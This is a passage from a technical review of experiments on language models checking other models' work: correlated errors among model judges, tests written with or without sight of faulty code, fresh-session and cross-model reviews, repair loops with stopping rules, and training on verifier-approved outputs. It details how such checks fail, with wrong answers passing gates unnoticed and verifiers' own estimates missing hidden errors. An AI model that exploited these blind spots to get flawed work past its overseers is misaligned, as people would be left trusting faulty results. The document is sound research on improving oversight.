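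effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of sentences, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights.

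Unanimous answers were also less reliable than they look. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors were independent, almost none of those answers would have been wrong.

The study's definition of an error calls for some caution, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. A model that sides with a large minority counts as wrong, and if all nine models do so, they appear to share a blind spot. The models also classified sentences rather than judging another model's work. In a further test, where they chose the better of two responses, the effective number of votes was again about two.

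**Accuracy against diversity.** For two verifiers that must both accept a candidate, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of accuracy from that of correlation. If the verifiers have false-acceptance rates *f*₁ and *f*₂ and the correlation between their verdicts on false claims is ρ, then

P(both accept a false claim) = *f*₁*f*₂ + ρ√(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)*f*₂(1 − *f*₂))

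The study covered 15 open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters and five sets of true and false claims. Its main tests used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true, instead of the models' written verdicts. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, ρ fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

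The formula explains why. If both verifiers have *f* = 0.2, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the more diverse partner is slightly less accurate, with *f* = 0.25, joint acceptance is 9.5%, so most of the benefit is lost. In the study, two of the five families had only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average. Without them, changing family still lowered joint acceptance by at most about one percentage point, while the rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Measuring a particular pair is therefore much more informative than knowing the models' families.

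The probes made fewer joint errors than the models' direct yes-or-no answers (9.1% compared with 13.3%) after the researchers adjusted both to accept the same share of claims. Almost all of this improvement came from higher accuracy, because the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the direct answers.

Measuring joint acceptance of false claims normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues measured part of it without this knowledge by asking two models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims jointly accepted in two models' direct answers were false. Using this method, they could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false.

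Counting contradictions can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent. More consistent models make a larger share of their joint errors this way, so a low count does not show that two verifiers are independent. The models judged fixed claims from datasets, and their verdicts may be more strongly correlated on answers that one of them has written, as when an agent checks its own work.

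## Experiments that vary the verifier's context, information and model

When a model is too lenient with its own work, developers can run the verifier in a fresh conversation, hide the code from it so that it works only from the task description, or switch to a different model. Several experiments from 2026 compare these approaches, mostly with verifiers that write tests. Hiding the code helps when the code is wrong, but the results on switching models conflict.

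### Five sets of tests for the same program

Sion and April varied the verifier's context, information and model. In a pilot, their generator, Claude Sonnet 5.5, solved 19 of 20 short programming tasks, which left too few errors to study. They moved to three small services that store data between requests, and planted faults in them. Each service has a specification with ten requirements, a correct reference program, a few visible tests and a larger hidden test suite. Each fault is a small change to the reference program, which then still passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. Sion and April wrote the first service (documents and payments, 14 faults), Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote the second (room booking, 17 faults), and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote the third (equipment loans, 15 faults), so the 46 faults do not all reflect the researchers' idea of a subtle bug.

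Each run had four steps:

1. The generator receives the specification and the visible tests. It writes the program and its own tests, and has up to five rounds to make them all pass.
2. A verifier writes more tests in a fresh conversation. It works from the specification alone, from the specification and the code, or from the specification first and the code afterwards. A verifier with access to the code also gets up to six slightly altered copies of the program that its tests failed to catch, and can add tests for them.
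3. For each failing test, the generator receives the input, the observed behaviour and the violated requirement, but not the test itself. It can repair the program or reject the complaint, for up to three rounds.
4. The researchers run every set of tests on the seeded faults. A fault counts as detected if at least one test fails on it. Tests that also fail on the reference program don't count, because their expected result is wrong.

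With five runs per service, each set of tests had 230 chances to detect a fault.

After the runs, Sion and April found a defect in their test harness. It called every test function without arguments, so any test that needed arguments crashed on every program, including the reference. This explained 282 of the 323 verifier tests they had counted as invalid. They then fixed the defect and rescored the same tests.

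| Tests written by | Faults detected, of 230 | Detected after rescoring | Tests with a wrong expected result | Correct programs blocked after rescoring, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator | 196 | 196 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Fresh copy, specification only | 209 | 216 | 1.9% | 6 |
| Fresh copy, specification and code | 216 | 219 | 1.0% | 6 |
| Fresh copy, specification first, then code | 220 | 221 | 0.7% | 8 |
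| GPT-5.5, specification first, then code | 197 | 200 | 2.3% | 0 |

Sion and April registered two hypotheses before the main runs. They predicted that the fresh copy with both phases would detect more faults than the generator's own tests, and it did. It detected 11 faults more often, one less often and 34 equally often (p = 0.006). They also predicted a difference between the fresh copy and GPT-5.5, without saying which would do better. The fresh copy detected 13 faults more often than GPT-5.5 and none less often (p = 0.0005). After rescoring, it detected 11 faults more often than the generator's tests and 10 more often than GPT-5.5, and none less often than either.

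The benefit of the fresh copy was uneven. On the loans service, every set of tests by Claude Sonnet 5.5 detected the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. Across the two services written by outside models, the fresh copy did better on seven faults, all from room booking.

The fresh copy differed from the generator in more than its context. Testing was its only job, and when it had access to the code, it also received the altered programs that its tests had missed. Those programs can't fully explain the gain, because the fresh copy that worked from the specification alone also detected more faults than the generator. But the experiment had no condition in which the generator spent the same extra effort on tests in its original conversation. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists a narrower objective as one reason a verifier can find errors that the same model missed as a generator, so some of the gain may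 come from the narrower job rather than the missing conversation history.

Because all 15 of the generator's programs were correct, the experiment measures only how thoroughly the tests cover the specification. It cannot show whether a fresh copy would notice a requirement that the generator had misunderstood, and without wrong candidates it gives no value for *f*.

It does give some information about *t*. With the strongest set of tests, a gate that required every test to pass would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs before rescoring. After rescoring it blocked 8, for a *t* of 0.47, even though fewer than one test in a hundred had a wrong expected result. If each test independently has a 0.7% chance of wrongly failing a correct program, a suite of 100 tests will block about half of all correct programs.

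Removing the tests that failed on the reference program reduced the blocks to two. Both came from tests of passwords with unencodable characters, a case the specification did not cover. A real project has no reference program to filter the tests with, so it may have to rely on the generator's objections, which were useful here. In one booking run, the generator refused to change its program and correctly explained that the tests had crashed because they lacked arguments.

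### Tests written after faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied what happens when the generator does make mistakes. They had five models each write ten solutions to every task in three collections of Python problems. They kept the solutions that ran but returned wrong results, dropped those that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, and chose the remaining solution that failed the fewest for each task.

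The models then wrote tests under several conditions. In the simplest, a model was given only the task description, in a fresh conversation. In others, it was given both the description and the faulty code, or only the faulty code. To imitate an ordinary coding session, the researchers also inserted the faulty solution into the conversation as the model's own reply to the task, then asked for tests.

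A test *triggers* a fault if its input makes the faulty program and the reference program behave differently. It *detects* the fault if it also fails on the faulty program and passes on the reference program. A test that triggers the fault but has the wrong expected result does not detect it.

Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while tests written after the code in the same conversation detected about 14%. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost when it saw the code, compared with using the description alone.

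| Model | Saw description and code in a fresh conversation | Had just written the code in the same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −9.1 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −15.2 | −13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.2 | −17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | −12.9 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −10.7 | −7.9 |
| Average | −13.2 | −12.7 |

The two columns are nearly the same. Starting a fresh conversation brought no clear benefit when the model could still see the faulty code, but hiding the code helped a lot. Tests based on both the code and the task description detected only 1.9 points more faults than tests based on the code alone, and the difference was not significant for any model.

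More elaborate prompting did not recover the loss. Konstantinou and colleagues had the models summarize the code first, reason step by step, or question and correct their own tests. With all three methods, the fault detection rate was on average 13 to 16 points lower than with the description alone. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the self-questioning method produced 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description, but still detected fewer faults.

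The description-only tests ran about as much of the program as those written in the same conversation, with line coverage (the share of the program's lines that the tests run) between 95% and 99% for both. The description-only tests often triggered the fewest faults while detecting the most. This suggests that the main difference was in the tests' expected results, although the researchers did not examine these directly.

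The researchers repeated the experiment on one of the three collections, using task descriptions that others had deliberately made vague or incomplete. Tests based on these descriptions still detected 11 to 14 points more faults than tests based on the original description and the code.

For a gate, detection rates of 25% and 14% correspond to an *f* of at most 0.75 and 0.86. The true values may be lower because a test with a wrong expected result can also reject a wrong program by accident. If half of the candidates are correct, precision at these upper limits is only 57% with the better workflow and 54% with the worse one, even if the gate passes every correct candidate. The researchers selected these faults for being hard to expose, so a gate would catch more of a generator's ordinary errors.

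**When reading the code helps.** In Sion and April's experiment, the fresh copy detected slightly more faults with the code than without it. The code was correct, so it could suggest cases to test without suggesting a wrong answer, and the verifier with access also received the altered programs. An agent cannot know in advance whether reading the code will help. It can avoid having to choose by writing tests from the specification and finalizing them before looking at the code. Tests written in this order detected the most faults in their experiment.

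A verifier that sees the code can also miss a question that the specification leaves open, because the code already answers it. Sion and April had left five such questions open for the documents service, including whether searches should ignore case outside the basic Latin alphabet. Fresh copies that started from the specification flagged the question about case in 7 of 10 runs. The generator and the fresh copy that saw the code from the start never flagged it, and neither did GPT-5.5, although it also started from the specification.

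### How a fault becomes the expected result

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) describes a bug in a widely used Java library that shows how this happens. The bug was in a method that should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents, even if Java stores them in different types of object. The faulty version passed the comparison to another method that returns "equal" only if both objects are of type `String`, so it reported that "abc" stored as a `String` differed from "abc" stored as a `StringBuilder`.

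A model given the faulty method wrote a test requiring the two to be different. The same model wrote a test requiring them to be equal when given the corrected method with the same prompt. The first test passes while the bug remains and fails when somebody fixes it, like the test in the free-shipping example.

The bug came from the library's history, and the model picked up the mistake from the code. This kind of false acceptance therefore does not require a shared blind spot, and a model from another family may make the same mistake if it reads the same code.

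Common measures of test quality, such as passing and coverage, do not reveal that a test expects the wrong result. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that such a test passes on the faulty code and covers it, so an evaluation based on these measures rewards it. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen examined this with 11 models and 318 methods that had contained real bugs. When the models wrote tests from the corrected methods, the models whose tests had higher branch coverage also detected more bugs (a correlation of 0.86 across models). When they wrote tests from the faulty methods, the correlation was weak.

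*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) found that tests detected slightly more bugs when the faulty code was closer to a correct solution, although one might expect such code to be more misleading because its fault is harder to notice. On HumanEval, tests detected 61.2% of bugs in the code most similar to a correct solution and 58.8% in the least similar. These rates are much higher than those of Konstantinou and colleagues, who kept only faults that were hard to expose.

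### Right inputs without the right answers

Hiding the code removes a source of wrong answers, but the verifier must still work out the right ones. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) tested this step separately in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. Using the same five models, they collected 73,785 faulty programs and selected 6,066 whose faults were triggered by fewer than a quarter of the available tests, with at most one program per model and task.

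Ordinary model-written test suites triggered 32% to 39% of these faults on average, depending on how the researchers selected the tests, but detected only 1% to 2%. In nearly all cases where a suite triggered the fault, the expected result was wrong or missing.

The researchers then kept only the inputs from the tests that triggered a fault. A model wrote new expected results from the task description, without seeing the faulty code. For suites selected by mutation testing, which judges tests by how many small artificial changes to a program they catch, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. The best result was a rise from 1.0% to 28.6% for GPT-5-mini's faults on BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use many software libraries. The original suites had triggered 77% of those faults, so nearly two-thirds of the triggered faults still went undetected.

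The figures for suites selected by line or branch coverage did not change. This is hard to explain, because new expected results should affect any suite that contains the rewritten tests, so the size of the average improvement is uncertain.

Exposure to the faulty code cannot explain the remaining failures. The model may misread the description when it writes the test, just as it did when it wrote the program. The description may also leave the behaviour unspecified, or the expected result may be hard to work out. Hamidi and colleagues did not separate these causes. Of these, only a repeated misreading is a clear reason to prefer a verifier that runs on a different model.

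### Reviews in fresh sessions and by other models

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers that list errors without running anything. It used ten programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The same model reviewed them once in the original conversation, twice in that conversation, or in a fresh session with or without the original request. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) later added reviewers from OpenAI and Google.

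| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reported errors that matched a planted one |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same model, same conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Same model, fresh session with the request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Same model, fresh session without the request | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4, without the request | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the request | 29.3% | 29.2% |
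| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without the request | 23.9% | 34.2% |

Song compared the reviewers by F1, which combines both columns. The fresh session without the request scored 28.6%, clearly better than a second review in the same conversation (21.7%) but not significantly better than a single review (27.1%).

The first version of the paper also reported a significant advantage for fresh sessions over the single review. Song later found that 92% of the findings in one run of the single reviews appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Because those findings might not have been genuine model output, Song excluded the run, and the advantage was no longer significant. Scores for the fresh sessions also varied widely, at 37%, 25% and 24% in three runs. The data therefore support a fresh session over a repeated review in the same conversation, but they do not show that a fresh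 session beats one ordinary self-review.

Changing the model had a similarly unclear effect on single reviews. GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%, not significantly higher than the fresh session with the same prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 27.0%, slightly lower than the original model in its own conversation.

The case for a different model is stronger when there are two reviews, though much of the gain may come from that model being a better reviewer than Claude. A fresh-session review by Claude Opus 4.6 and a review by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh-session reviews by Claude. On the 29 pieces where all reviews succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4%, and the mixed pair's 56.6% was not significantly better.

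The mixed pair's misses were also correlated. Claude's review missed 62.7% of the errors and GPT-5.4's missed 57.3%. If their misses had been independent, both reviews would have missed the same 36% of the errors, but they missed the same 43%. Some planted errors were probably hard for any reviewer, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

Song's results are also uncertain because an automatic matcher scored them and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The matcher compared each finding with the planted errors by line number, keywords and error type. The planted errors were described in Korean, but 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were mostly in English, so the matcher may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.

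### Why the results on different models disagree

GPT-5.5 did not improve detection in Sion and April's experiment, while Lu and colleagues found larger gains from verifiers from other model families than from self-verification. The two results are compatible if the experiments measured different things, and the experiments differ in at least three ways.

**Unequal capability.** Sion and April compared a single pair of models, so they could not separate the effect of changing provider from that of using a weaker verifier. The tests GPT-5.5 wrote from the specification, before it saw any code, detected 184 of the 230 possible cases, while the fresh copy's detected 213. GPT-5.5 also used fewer tokens, 70,000 per run compared with 126,000.

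Another model also had little room to do better, because the fresh copy missed only 10 of the 230 cases, and these involved no more than four faults. On the other 42 faults, GPT-5.5 could at best match it. So although the experiment could readily show that GPT-5.5 was a worse verifier, it was poorly suited to showing that a different model has different blind spots.

Song's results also suggest that capability matters. The other models' scores, with and without the request, ranged from 24.0% to 32.3%, a much wider spread than the difference between the original conversation and a fresh session. But capability doesn't fully explain the results of studies in which verifiers from other model families did better. In Jin and colleagues' medical-image experiment, all six models favoured their own errors even after the analysis controlled for each verifier's leniency.

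Lu and colleagues had verifiers judge finished answers, and none of their nine problem sets involved programming. Verification helped most in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles, and less in factual recall, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Sion and April's verifiers instead wrote tests that ran on real programs, so the result depended heavily on which cases the tests covered.

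In Song's experiment, the benefit of using a different model varied with the type of work. On tutorials, all six combinations of outside model and prompt scored between 30% and 42%, while the four kinds of review by Claude scored between 17% and 25%. On code, Claude in a fresh session scored highest, at 41%, and GPT-5.4's best score was 37%. Song did not test these differences for significance, and there were only ten pieces of each type. The code result is consistent with the lack of benefit in Sion and April's programming tasks, but the evidence is too limited to support a general rule for code.

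**Seeded and natural errors.** The faults in Sion and April's experiment came from the researchers and two outside models, so they are weak evidence of the mistakes Claude Sonnet 5.5 tends to make. In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 produced the errors itself, but on instruction rather than by accident. Neither experiment could properly test whether using a different model as the verifier avoids shared blind spots, which is the main reason for using one.

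Suppose a fresh copy of the generator misses 20% of seeded faults but 40% of the generator's own errors, because it shares some of the misreadings behind them. A somewhat weaker model from another family misses 35% of both. The fresh copy is clearly better at finding seeded faults, but the other model is slightly better at finding the generator's own errors, which are the ones the gate has to catch.

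Lu and colleagues used the generators' own wrong answers, which makes their results more relevant to this question, although many of those answers came from weaker models whose errors are easier to catch. Konstantinou and colleagues used natural errors in code but did not compare verifiers from different families. A direct test would take wrong programs from several models and have every model write tests for all of them, with and without seeing the code. It could also show how much using a different model still helps once the code is hidden.

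## Experiments on repair loops and on training from accepted outputs

When a verifier rejects a candidate, many agents revise it instead of starting again. The *repair rate* *r* is the chance that a revision makes a wrong candidate correct, and the *damage rate* *d* is the chance that it makes wrong a correct candidate that the verifier rejected by mistake. If developers use the verdicts to choose training data, the verifier's errors also shape the next version of the generator.

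### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, tested a repair loop with a 2023 version of GPT-4. The model proposed a solution, then judged and criticized it in a separate query. Each new attempt could draw on all earlier attempts and criticisms. The loop ended when the model approved a solution or after 15 rounds.

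The researchers used 100 instances of each of four problems. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. In Blocksworld, it has to plan how to stack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with obscured names.

| Problem | Solved in one attempt | Solved with self-critique | Solved in 15 fresh attempts with an exact verifier | GPT-4's *t* | GPT-4's *f* |
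|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 68% | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 9% | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Self-critique lowered the success rate on three of the four problems, mainly because *t* was low, whereas most of the failures described so far came from a high *f*. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected more than 95% of correct solutions, so the loop discarded them and usually ran out of rounds on a later, worse attempt. In graph colouring, it accepted correct solutions slightly less often than wrong ones, and its criticisms referred to links that did not exist in the network.

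Stechly and colleagues also replaced GPT-4's verdicts with those of an exact verifier, and concluded that detailed feedback added little to trying again. Their results support this for three of the problems but not for Blocksworld, where the model solved 60% of instances when told only that its plan was wrong and 87% when told what its first mistake was.

Later models did much better at criticizing their own plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave the verifying model the rules for every Blocksworld action and told it to check the plan step by step, working out where the blocks were after each move. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on Blocksworld rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. The smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve, which suggests that better instructions alone were not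 enough. With a majority vote of five critiques, Gemini did almost as well as with an exact verifier.

These models date from October 2024, and current ones are far stronger. But the improvement may depend on the task. A Blocksworld plan is correct if every action follows a short list of rules and the last one reaches the goal, so checking it is mostly a matter of applying the rules carefully. An agent judging whether its patch resolves a vague issue has no such list. Even in planning, Gemini's success rate on a harder set of delivery problems rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%.

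A verifier can also correctly reject an answer but give useless feedback. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the example of a counting problem whose answer is 48. A model not trained as a verifier correctly rejected the answer 54, but its explanation described the reasoning behind 54 as correct. Such feedback makes the agent revise its work without identifying what to change.

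### When another repair helps

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, propose a rule called VRR-Stop for deciding whether to repair again. It starts from a simple model of what repair does. If a share *Q* of candidates is correct and the agent revises all of them once, the new share is

*Q*′ = *Q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *Q*)*r*

The first term counts correct candidates that survive, and the second counts wrong ones that the revision fixes. Repair raises the share only if *Q* is below

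*r* / (*r* + *d*)

Suppose *r* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.1, so a revision is twice as likely to fix a wrong candidate as to break a correct one. The threshold is 67%. If 80% of candidates are correct at the start, one round of repair lowers the share to 76% and a second lowers it to 73%. Further rounds move it toward 67%. Repair can therefore lower the accuracy of a usually correct generator's output even when the fix rate is higher than the break rate, because there are many more correct candidates to break.

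An agent can avoid much of this damage by repairing only the candidates the verifier rejects. With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, 92% of the accepted candidates in this example are correct, which is above the threshold, compared with 36% of the rejected ones, which is below it. Repairing only the rejected candidates raises the overall share of correct candidates from 80% to 82%, assuming *r* and *d* are the same for them as for the rest. With a verifier that rejects nearly everything, like GPT-4 on graph colouring, this policy is hardly different from repairing every candidate.

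**Rising acceptance, falling correctness.** The share of candidates that the verifier accepts in any round is

acceptance rate = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*Q*

If *t* and *f* stay constant and *t* is larger than *f*, the acceptance rate falls whenever *Q* does, so a team could notice the damage. But revising in response to the verifier's objections may also raise *f*. If *Q* falls from 80% to 73% while *f* rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the acceptance rate rises from 78% to 82%. In a loop that stops once the verifier accepts a candidate, the share of tasks with an accepted candidate cannot fall from round to round, even if correctness does.

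The paper's main experiment used GSM8K, a set of school word problems. To stress the repair step, the researchers altered a number or condition in the repairer's copy of the problem, while the verifier and the final grading used the original. In one run, the first answer of $75 was correct, but the verifier approved it in only four of eight checks. The repairer's copy had "every 17 minutes" instead of "every 10 minutes", and the repairer changed the answer to $40. The verifier approved the new answer in six of eight checks.

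### Deciding from repeated votes

VRR-Stop checks each candidate eight times and turns the votes into a probability that the candidate is correct. Each approval multiplies the odds by *t*/*f*, as in the Odds Law, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*). With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, an approval triples the odds and a rejection divides them by seven.

In the example with a starting probability of 80%, six approvals out of eight raise the probability to 98%, five lower it to 74%, and four lower it to 12%. The threshold is 67%, so the agent submits after five or more approvals and repairs after four or fewer. If the agent repairs a candidate that has a probability *b* of being correct, the probability becomes *b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)*r*, and eight new votes then update it. After four approvals and one repair, the candidate starts the next round with a 28% probability of being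 correct.

The large jumps between four, five and six approvals depend on treating the votes as independent, so the rule is overconfident if the votes mostly repeat one another. The rule also compares submitting now with making exactly one more repair, without accounting for the possible effects of later rounds.

To apply the rule, a team needs values for *r*, *d*, *t* and *f*. Wu, Shen and colleagues estimated *r* and *d* from up to 300 pairs of answers, one from before repair and one from after, whose correctness was known. They estimated *t* and *f* without knowing which answers were correct. They split the candidates into those the verifier accepted often and those it accepted rarely, and treated the first group as correct. If a wrong answer falls in the verifier's blind spot, so that the verifier accepts it almost every time, it probably ends up in the group treated as correct. On one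 set of 300 answers, the method estimated *f* at 0.23, when the true value was 0.49.

If the estimates of these rates are unreliable, the paper recommends VRR-Guard, a fallback that doesn't need them. Each candidate can get up to eight approvals, and the agent keeps its first candidate unless a later one gets at least five more. A first candidate with four or more approvals is therefore never replaced, because a later one would need at least nine. In the run with the altered problem, this rule would have kept the correct answer of $75.

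### What the stopping rule achieved

The table shows the share of correct final answers on GSM8K. In each row, a single model generated, verified and repaired the answers. "Five forced repairs" means that the agent revised every answer five times regardless of the votes.

| Model and setting | *r* | *d* | Threshold | No repair | Five forced repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
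| Qwen2.5-3B, unaltered problem | 0.42 | 0.02 | 95% | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, stress | 0.32 | 0.79 | 29% | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, stress | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0% | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B, stress | 0.01 | 0.86 | 2% | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, stress | 0.05 | 0.94 | 5% | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

The paper's main result is that VRR-Stop beat five forced repairs by 60.6 percentage points in the first stress setting. Forced repair is a weak baseline there because each revision probably ruins a correct answer. Compared with no repair, VRR-Stop gained 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to +4.8). Stopping at the first majority approval scored 69.0%.

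The source of this small gain is also unclear. When the researchers gave the same rule the true rates instead of its own estimates, it reached only 69.4%. If the model described the loop accurately, the true rates should not have made the decisions worse.

When the problem was unaltered, repair clearly helped and seldom did damage. The starting accuracy was well below the 95% threshold, and repairing every answer five times worked best. It beat VRR-Stop by 3 points, because VRR-Stop stopped too early on some answers, and it beat the more cautious VRR-Guard by 6.5 points.

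Llama-3-8B gave almost no information as a verifier, accepting 39% of correct answers and 36% of wrong ones. Its votes therefore didn't form two distinct groups, and the method for estimating *t* and *f* broke down. The method estimated *t* at 0.92, so VRR-Stop treated a rejection as strong evidence of an error, even though the model rejected 61% of correct answers. Repair then turned almost all the correct answers it was applied to into wrong ones. More data made the estimate worse, since it had been 0.73 with 120 answers. Comparing acceptance rates on a few answers already known to be correct or wrong would have revealed the problem.

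VRR-Guard avoided this collapse by keeping nearly all the original answers. The researchers chose its five-vote margin by trying every margin from zero to eight on the same recorded runs, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

**A strong verifier.** In another GSM8K setting, a separately trained verifier had a *t* about 0.8 higher than its *f*, but five forced repairs still reduced accuracy from 72.7% to 9.7%. The verifier could not prevent this drop because forced repair ignores its verdict. Accuracy also fell under the stopping rule, to 66.3%, even though the rule was given the true rates. A good verifier sends fewer correct answers to repair, but whether the ones it does send stay correct depends on the repairer.

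The model assumes that *r* and *d* stay constant from round to round, but the data contradict this. With the first-round rates, it predicts that after five forced repairs, 94% of answers would be correct in the setting with the unaltered problem and 29% in the first stress setting. The actual figures were 87.5% and 11.6%. With the unaltered problem, the repair rate fell from about 0.42 in the first round to 0.03 in the fifth, presumably because the easy errors were fixed first.

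A sudden change is even harder to handle. In one test, the researchers cut the first answers short and gave the repairer the altered problem only from the third repair onward. Accuracy rose from 45% to 87% after two repairs, then fell to 12% by the sixth. VRR-Stop ended at 69%, because the first rounds contained no evidence that the repairer was about to get the wrong problem.

The damage rates of 79% to 94% come from small, old models that were repairing answers to the wrong question, so they don't show how often ordinary agents do damage. Something similar could happen in a long run if the agent's notes misstate the task, but nobody knows how often that occurs. Patel and colleagues' data on hidden defects are better evidence of how much damage a recent model does. GPT-5.6 Sol's losses on the original task after a review step imply a damage rate of at least 17% if the review caused all of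 them. With *d* = 0.17, a generator that is right 84% of the time needs a repair rate of about 0.9 to gain anything from revising all its work.

### Why some errors never reach the correction pool

Unlike a repair, which affects one task, a verdict used for training affects every later task. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) examines systems in which a cheap student model answers each question and a verifier decides whether the answer is good enough. If the verifier rejects it, an expensive teacher model answers instead. The developers can then train the student on the teacher's corrections, hoping that it will need the teacher less often.

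Suppose the student gets 40 of 100 answers wrong and the verifier has an *f* of 0.3. The verifier rejects 28 of the wrong answers, and the teacher's corrections go into the training data. The other 12 reach users, and nobody corrects them because the system treats them as correct. If the student learns from all 28 corrections and nothing else changes, it will make 12 errors per 100 answers, and the verifier will accept all of them. The student's error rate, 1 − *p*, has fallen from 0.4 to 0.12, but *f* has risen from 0.3 to 1. Their product is still 0.12, so users get as many wrong answers as before.

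This product, (1 − *p*)*f* before training, is the *error floor* in the paper's theory. Training can reduce errors below this floor if learning from the visible mistakes also reduces the hidden ones.

The researchers tested the theory in a simulation with a simple classifier as the student, a teacher that made no mistakes, and a verifier that approved anything in a fixed region covering 70% of the inputs. At the start, the student was wrong 43.8% of the time and *f* was 0.76. The table shows the results after eight rounds, averaged over 20 runs.

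| Verifier and training data | Student's error rate | Wrong answers reaching users |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect verifier, no training | 43.8% | 33.4% |
| Imperfect verifier, corrections only | 30.4% | 24.9% |
| Imperfect verifier, corrections and accepted answers | 35.6% | 29.6% |
| Perfect verifier, corrections only | 28.3% | 0% |

Training on corrections reduced the errors reaching users from 33.4% to 24.9%, which is below the theoretical floor. The student's remaining errors were harder to catch than the original ones, with an *f* of 0.82. Adding accepted answers to the training data made things worse, because the student then learned from its own undetected mistakes.

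The missing corrections explain less of the difference in errors reaching users than the theory suggests. A student trained with a perfect verifier still made errors 28.3% of the time, 2.1 percentage points less than one trained with the imperfect verifier. The student was too simple to learn the task fully with either verifier. Users saw more errors with the imperfect verifier mainly because it let through the student's remaining errors, which the perfect verifier stopped.

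Rajput and colleagues also simulated two remedies:

- **Several verifiers.** With four verifiers whose blind regions were unrelated, and rejection if any of them objected, the errors reaching users fell to 14%. Unlike real models from different families, these verifiers had statistically independent blind spots by design.
- **Random audits.** Checking 40% of the answers against the truth and adding the hidden errors to the training data reduced the figure only to 22%. An audit of this kind improves the student but leaves the gate as it was, which probably explains much of the gap between the two remedies.

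The researchers acknowledge that a lasting floor follows almost arithmetically from the simulation's design. They could not reproduce it with real language models, because training on the corrections made the students worse. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the true share of wrong answers reaching users on GSM8K ranged from 14% to 32% over the rounds, while the verifier's estimate stayed near 3%. These figures come from a single training run, but the gap is large, and no measurement that relies on the same verifier could have revealed it.

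A stronger verifier closed most of the gap but sent more questions to the teacher than necessary. On hard competition problems, GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of the student's wrong answers, compared with 42% for GPT-4o-mini. But it sent 46% of all questions to the teacher, although the student was wrong on only 39%. Using the expensive teacher on nearly half of the questions loses much of the savings from having a cheap student.

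### Training on self-approved code

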